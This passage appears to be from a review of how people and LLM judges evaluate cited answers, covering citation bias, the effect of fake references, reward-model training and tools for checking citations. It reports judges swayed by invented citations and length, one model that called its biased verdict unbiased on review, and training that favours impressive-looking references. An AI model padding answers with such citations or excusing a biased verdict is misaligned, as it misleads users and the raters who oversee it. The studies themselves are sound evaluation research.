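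The table gives results for the SciArena comparisons. Each number is the change in an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points, when the answer is one standard deviation higher on that feature. Numbers in parentheses are not statistically significant.

| Judge | Variety of sources | Number of citations | Length | Content the other answer lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 | (−1.2) | +4.2 |
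| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 | +11.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 | (+1.4) | +11.1 | +13.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2 | (−0.4) | +9.4 | +18.0 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | +7.0 | −12.8 | (0.0) | +9.2 |

All four models favored varied sources more strongly than the researchers did. This may be partly because the researchers' votes combine the tastes of many people, which weakens any one pattern, while each model applies one set of preferences throughout. The models differed on the number of citations. Skywork-Critic penalized extra citations more than three times as heavily as the researchers did, while Gemma and Qwen showed no clear preference.

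The three general-purpose judges also favored longer answers, but the researchers did not. Telling the judges to ignore length changed only 1–3% of their decisions.

In ResearchQA, none of the four judges clearly penalized mismatches between the citations and the reference list. The mismatches were visible in the text, and a simple program could have counted them, so lack of access to the papers doesn't explain this.

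Hou and colleagues then altered the reference lists in ResearchQA and left the rest of each answer unchanged. When they changed the years to future ones or wrong past ones, or scrambled the words in the titles, the judges chose the altered answer 6–20 percentage points less often. Wrong past years lowered that rate more than future years did, even though a paper cannot come from the future. The judges may have learned in training when some of the papers came out, or the random years may have made the sources look old.

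When the researchers swapped the web addresses so that each title was paired with another paper's address, the altered answer's chances fell by only 2–4 points, and the effect was statistically significant for only two judges. Of the four changes, this one would cause the most trouble for a reader who clicked a link, because it would lead to the wrong paper.

### Judges and invented references

Adding fake references to an answer tests more directly whether the appearance of evidence sways a judge. Guiming Chen and colleagues did this with human and model judges in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024). *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that those fake references could disrupt the models' verdicts, and it uses a similar method. In one of its examples, an answer claims that 3.11 is greater than 3.8 and cites an invented textbook on comparing decimals.

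Ye and colleagues tested six judges on 150 comparisons. Judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the answers stay the same, so the effect of a fake citation is the increase over that usual rate. ChatGPT changed 34% of its verdicts after the researchers added a fake citation and 9% when they only repeated the comparison. GPT-4 Turbo changed 15% and 14%, so the citations had almost no effect on it. For the other four judges, fake citations raised the rate by 5–14 percentage points. Invented books and quotations had more effect than invented web addresses. These rates count changes in both directions, so they don't show how often a judge switched to the answer with the fake citation.

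In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer judges on 500 questions with known answers. They had a model add invented studies, institutions and scholarly jargon to the wrong answer and kept the right answer plain. The table shows how often each judge still chose the right answer.

| Judge | Ordinary instructions | Warned about false authority | Asked to review its verdict |
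|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

With ordinary instructions, Gemma's accuracy was close to chance. The judges might have made some of these mistakes without the fake citations, but a related test suggests that the questions weren't especially hard. Yin and colleagues took questions from the same source and made the wrong answers sound certain and the right ones hesitant. The three judges still chose the right answer 92–99% of the time. Signs of authority therefore misled them much more than a confident tone did, although the experiment can't separate the effect of the citations from that of the jargon.

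A warning before the verdict helped more than a review afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6 got 106 of the 500 comparisons wrong with ordinary instructions. The warning corrected 62 of those mistakes, and the review corrected 28. In its reviews, Claude typically identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still judged its verdict unbiased because the wrong answer was relevant to the question.

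Citations can also mislead models that aren't acting as judges. Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested seven models and found that adding a citation to a claim made them hallucinate more often, whether the citation was real or invented.

Giving judges the sources should help, but it matters who selects the text. The model judge that Hwang and colleagues studied checks claims against excerpts from the cited papers, but the research systems being tested supply those excerpts, so the judge has the same problem as WebGPT's raters. A judge that fetched the full papers could find anything the excerpts left out.

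### From a verdict to a model's citations

When a person or a model judge compares two cited answers, the record usually contains the answers and the choice, but not the reason for it or whether anyone opened a source. A reward model can therefore pick up features that had nothing to do with the choice, and training an answering model on its scores can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its original behavior by subtracting a penalty from the reward. In the standard version of this method, with a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the ideal trained model $\pi$ is related to the original model $\pi_0$ by:

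$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} \cdot e^{(r_A - r_B)/\lambda}$$

Suppose the original model was equally likely to write answers A and B, and A gets a reward score 0.3 higher because its reference list looks more impressive. That gap corresponds to a judge who prefers A only 57% of the time. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the ideal trained model would be about 20 times ($e^3$) as likely to write A as B. Real training usually stops well short of that ideal, but it still shifts the model toward A.

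The effect on citations would depend on whose verdicts were used to train a reward model. If the model learned the pattern in SciArena's votes, it would favor supporting citations over irrelevant ones. If it learned Skywork-Critic's preferences, it would favor answers with fewer citations, which could leave more claims without a source. Training on verdicts from any of the four judges would do little to teach a model to fix mismatched references.

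These are predictions from the judges' verdicts. *SciArena*, Hou and colleagues, Ye and colleagues, and Yin and colleagues all studied how judges choose between answers, but none of them trained an answering model on those choices and then audited its citations. Wen and colleagues found that such training can make raters accept more wrong answers, but they didn't measure citations. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same pairs of answers, one with verdicts from judges who had read the cited pages and the other with verdicts from judges who had seen only the answers. It would then compare the two copies' citation recall and precision on new questions.

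## What makes people check

Showing sources can help people reject a wrong answer, even when most don't open them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults eight questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Theta, a fictional assistant, replied to each question, and half of its replies were wrong. A reply could include an explanation, three links, both or neither. The links came from Perplexity, and the researchers found them real, relevant and mostly accurate.

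| What Theta's reply included | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People often agreed with the wrong answers because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. Links reduced agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points when the answer came without an explanation, but by only about six points when it came with one, as answers from generative search engines usually do.

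Participants opened at least one link in 22–28% of the tasks that included links. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one in all four of their tasks with links. People describe themselves as more careful than this. *When Should I Trust This* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users in which only 39 said they never verify answers, though verifying could also mean searching elsewhere or asking a friend.

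When Theta was wrong, participants still got the right answer in 37.0% of the tasks where they opened a link, 24.2% where they left the links closed, and 19.5% where there were no links. People who open links may be more careful anyway, so the gap between 37.0% and 24.2% probably overstates the benefit of opening one. The difference between 24.2% and 19.5% is small enough to be due to chance.

Links also made people more confident in their answers. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, links raised participants' average confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although only 31.8% of those final answers were right.

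Theta was wrong far more often than a good current system would be on such questions. If a system is right with probability $a$, and people agree with its right answers at rate $A_r$ and its wrong ones at rate $A_w$, the share of questions they get right is:

$$a A_r + (1-a)(1-A_w)$$

With $a$ at 0.9 and the rates from the table, people would get 72.1% right with explanations alone and 74.2% with explanations and links. Someone who accepted every answer would get 90% right. People would presumably agree more often with a system they knew to be reliable, but the example shows that links can't help much if people also reject many right answers. All the links in this experiment were good, but Kim and colleagues warn that poor links could make wrong answers look more trustworthy, and Ding and colleagues found higher trust even with random citations.

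### Evidence on the same page

People read much more of the evidence when they don't have to leave the page. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) asked 208 people to judge eight claims that an AI system had labeled true or false. Each claim came with two documents that opened inside the task page. Of the participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim they judged, and only three people opened none.

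These results contrast sharply with Kim and colleagues', but the two experiments differed in more than layout. The fact-checking participants had up to five minutes per claim and were told to decide whether to rely on the AI or do more research, which is close to asking them to check. They accepted 73% of the correct labels and 36% of the wrong ones. Everyone had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence improved those decisions.

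Seeing the AI's reasoning made people read less. Of the participants who saw it, 55–57% opened all the documents, compared with 83% of those who didn't. The researchers had removed the publishers' names, and some participants took statistics in a document as a sign that its source was reliable.

He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, had 394 people use a chatbot to research a policy question and write a short essay. One group saw no sources. The others saw the same source details in a list they had to expand, a card that appeared when they hovered over a citation, a list below each answer, or a sidebar next to the text.

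People hovered over sources 24 to 27 times on average when the details were always visible, and only four or five times when they weren't. Many of those extra hovers may have been accidental, because large cards are easy to cross with a mouse. In every version, people clicked less than once on average over a conversation of at least four messages. The average was lowest with hover cards, at 0.32, and highest with the list that people had to expand, at 0.85, so a preview may replace a visit to the page. Ouyang and Narechania also found that students hovered more often than they clicked with all nine assistants.

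That exchange may be worthwhile if the preview contains the sentence that supports the claim, but the system selects what the preview shows. The display had little effect on trust. He and Liu tested 48 effects on participants' ratings of the chatbot and its answers. Four were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. They didn't measure whether the essays were accurate.

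In a later experiment with 372 people, *Seeing to Think* (He and Liu, 2026) required each essay to cite at least four sources. When answers had many citations, people with the sidebar wrote essays that an automated grader scored higher for critical thinking. But participants could meet the requirement by dragging a source's card into the essay without opening the page, so requiring citations is a weak substitute for requiring people to read the sources.

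Highlighting can change which answers people accept. Warren, Eser and colleagues cite one experiment in which marking the uncertain parts of an answer made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more correct ones. In another experiment they cite, highlighting text according to how factual it was made answers easier to validate and increased trust. In their own interviews with eight chatbot users, people preferred excerpts from the source to bare links because excerpts took less work to check. This fits Worledge and colleagues' finding that raters verify quotations faster than paraphrases.

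### What a rater has to do

A developer can't make readers check, but it can decide what raters must do before they vote.

| Procedure | Example | What a rater can easily miss | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional links | Search Arena | Any fault on a page they don't open | The vote |
| Evidence supplied with the answer | GopherCite | Context or contrary evidence that the quote leaves out | A judgment of the quote |
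| Pasting the supporting sentences | The 2023 Stanford audit | Evidence on pages that the answer doesn't cite | The sentences the rater relied on |

Supplying quotes is the easiest way to get raters to look at evidence, but the system under test usually picks the quotes. Requiring raters to paste a supporting passage from the source makes them at least visit the page, and software can confirm that the passage appears there. But a rater who marks a citation as unsupported has nothing to paste, so a hurried rater has a reason to reject good citations. Developers could catch this by mixing in citations that they already know are sound.

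Raters may also check more if they know someone will see what they did. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. They opened sources at a rate of 63.8%, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment. The tasks differed, and the researchers suggested prompts that asked ChatGPT for sources, so observation explains at most part of the gap.

Checking every citation is affordable for short answers. At the 2023 audit's rate of $1 and four minutes per answer, checking both answers behind each of Search Arena's 12,652 votes would cost:

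$$12{,}652 \times 2 \times \$1 \approx \$25{,}300, \qquad \frac{12{,}652 \times 2 \times 4}{60} \approx 1{,}690 \text{ hours}$$

Today's longer answers would cost more to check. Rao and colleagues counted an average of 41 links per query from OpenAI's research agent. At 30 seconds per link, checking one such report would take about 21 minutes and cost $5, and checking both reports in each pair for the same number of votes would cost about $130,000. A difficult paper would probably take longer than 30 seconds to check.

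Raters can change which answer wins by checking only some of the citations. The flawed answer in the earlier example has eight citations, each with a one-in-four chance of being bad, and it wins 60% of votes when raters miss the fault and 20% when they catch it. If software picks two of the eight citations at random and the rater has to paste support for both, the rater has a $1 - 0.75^2$, or about 44%, chance of finding a bad one. The flawed answer then wins 42.5% of votes, and a reward model trained on those votes would learn to score it lower.

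Checking two citations in every answer, at 30 seconds each, would take 420 hours and cost about $6,300 for all of Search Arena's votes. The software has to choose the citations, because raters would tend to pick the easiest ones. This method would miss claims without citations, so raters would need to look for those separately.

### Link repair and support checks

Software can fix some faults before a reader or rater sees the answer. Rao and colleagues' link-checking tool lets a model test each cited link the way they did in their audit, replace the faulty ones and test the replacements.

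On 435 questions, this reduced the share of broken links from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the small model GPT-5 nano kept proposing addresses that the tool had already rejected, sometimes for up to 14 rounds, and 7.5% of its final links were still broken.

The tool couldn't classify 10–20% of the links that the three larger models proposed, often because a site blocked automated visits or required payment. When the researchers opened a sample of these links in a real browser, 11% were dead. At that rate, the unclassified links would add roughly one or two broken links per hundred, more than the number the tool found remaining. The tool would also pass a working link that leads to the wrong page, such as the PubMed number that led to an eye study instead of a vaccine trial.

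Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder. Rao and colleagues cite one tool, SemanticCite, that does this with 84% accuracy. Another, CiteGuard, scores 68% on citation attribution, close to the 70% that people reach, but it doesn't flag invented links. A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a checker's errors are mostly bad citations it accepts or good ones it rejects.

The difference matters to whoever acts on the result. With $u$ for the share of unsupported citations, and $S$ and $R$ again for the shares of bad ones caught and good ones accepted, the share of bad citations among those that pass is:

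$$\frac{u(1-S)}{u(1-S) + (1-u)R}$$

The table applies this to the two checkers from the earlier comparison on scientific claims, assuming that 10% of citations are unsupported.

| Checker | Citations flagged | Flagged citations that are bad | Passed citations that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore | 14% | 38% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 16% | 2% |

A developer could have raters review only the citations that an automatic checker flags. If the cost falls in proportion to the number of citations reviewed, the $25,300 bill drops to about $3,600 with AttrScore, which catches 54% of the bad citations, or $14,600 with GPT-4o, which catches 92%. Both checkers are fairly old, and a newer one could do better, but developers would have to measure how often it misses bad citations and how often it flags good ones on their own system's output.

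### A passage for every claim

A reader given a citation to a 40-page paper still has to find the relevant sentence. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes that research agents store a link from each claim to the specific excerpts behind it, along with the reasoning steps in between. Each link would record whether the excerpt supports or contradicts the claim, and how strong any support is. The agent would check these links while writing and hold back claims that failed the check.

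They suggest four measures for such a system. Provenance coverage is the share of claims that a reader can trace all the way back to a source, and provenance soundness is close to citation precision:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{fully traceable claims}}{\text{all claims}}, \qquad \text{soundness} = \frac{\text{claim–source pairs that pass a support check}}{\text{all cited pairs}}$$

Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts among the retrieved sources that the report discloses. Audit effort is the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim.

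A soundness score computed by software includes any errors its support checker makes. Contradiction transparency would penalize a report that left out a conflicting study the agent had retrieved, but not an agent that never searched for one. The model could also have written the stored reasoning after choosing its answer, as Wallat and colleagues found with citations. Audit effort is the most useful of the four for predicting whether people will check, because it measures how much work checking takes. Rasheed and colleagues illustrate the scores with an invented example and don't test whether readers would follow the links.

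*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle et al., 2026) describes an interface for questions about research papers. The interface splits both the answer and the papers into separate claims and matches them. Clicking a claim in the answer shows the matching claim from a paper and its evidence. The interface also lists relevant claims that the answer left out, which ordinary citations can't show. It was slow, at about 90 seconds per question. It lowered people's trust in the answers but didn't significantly change how much they relied on them.

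### Trusting a "verified" mark

After software checks a citation, a visible mark can tell the reader, but people may trust the mark without checking, just as they trust citations. The closest evidence comes from labels that report a chatbot's confidence. One of the people Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

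The same researchers then showed 5,151 American chatbot users a screenshot of one conversation about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and came with source icons, a statement of high or low confidence, both or neither. The stated confidence did not depend on whether the answer was right.

People who saw a high confidence level rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those who saw a low one rated it at 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77, and wrong ones 3.62, so a meaningless label affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. Both effects are small, and source icons made no clear difference to perceived accuracy compared with no label. The screenshots had no working links, so the experiment couldn't measure whether labels made people check less.

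After participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of label no longer affected their trust. Trust fell further when a wrong answer had a high-confidence label, so users could eventually lose trust in a company that labels answers carelessly. But chatbot users seldom learn the correct answer right away, so they may never revise their first impression.

A "verified" mark would at least give some information, unlike the labels in this experiment. Suppose AttrScore marked every citation it passed. Of 100 citations, ten would be bad, and about five of those would be marked. A reader who opens only one citation would have a 10% chance of finding a bad one by picking at random, and a 38% chance by picking an unmarked one. A rater who would have checked all 100 carefully, but now skips the marked ones, would find about five bad citations instead of ten. The mark could help readers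 who check very little, provided they treat its absence as a warning, but it could also make thorough raters miss more bad citations. A developer could show the marks to readers and hide them from raters until they have voted.
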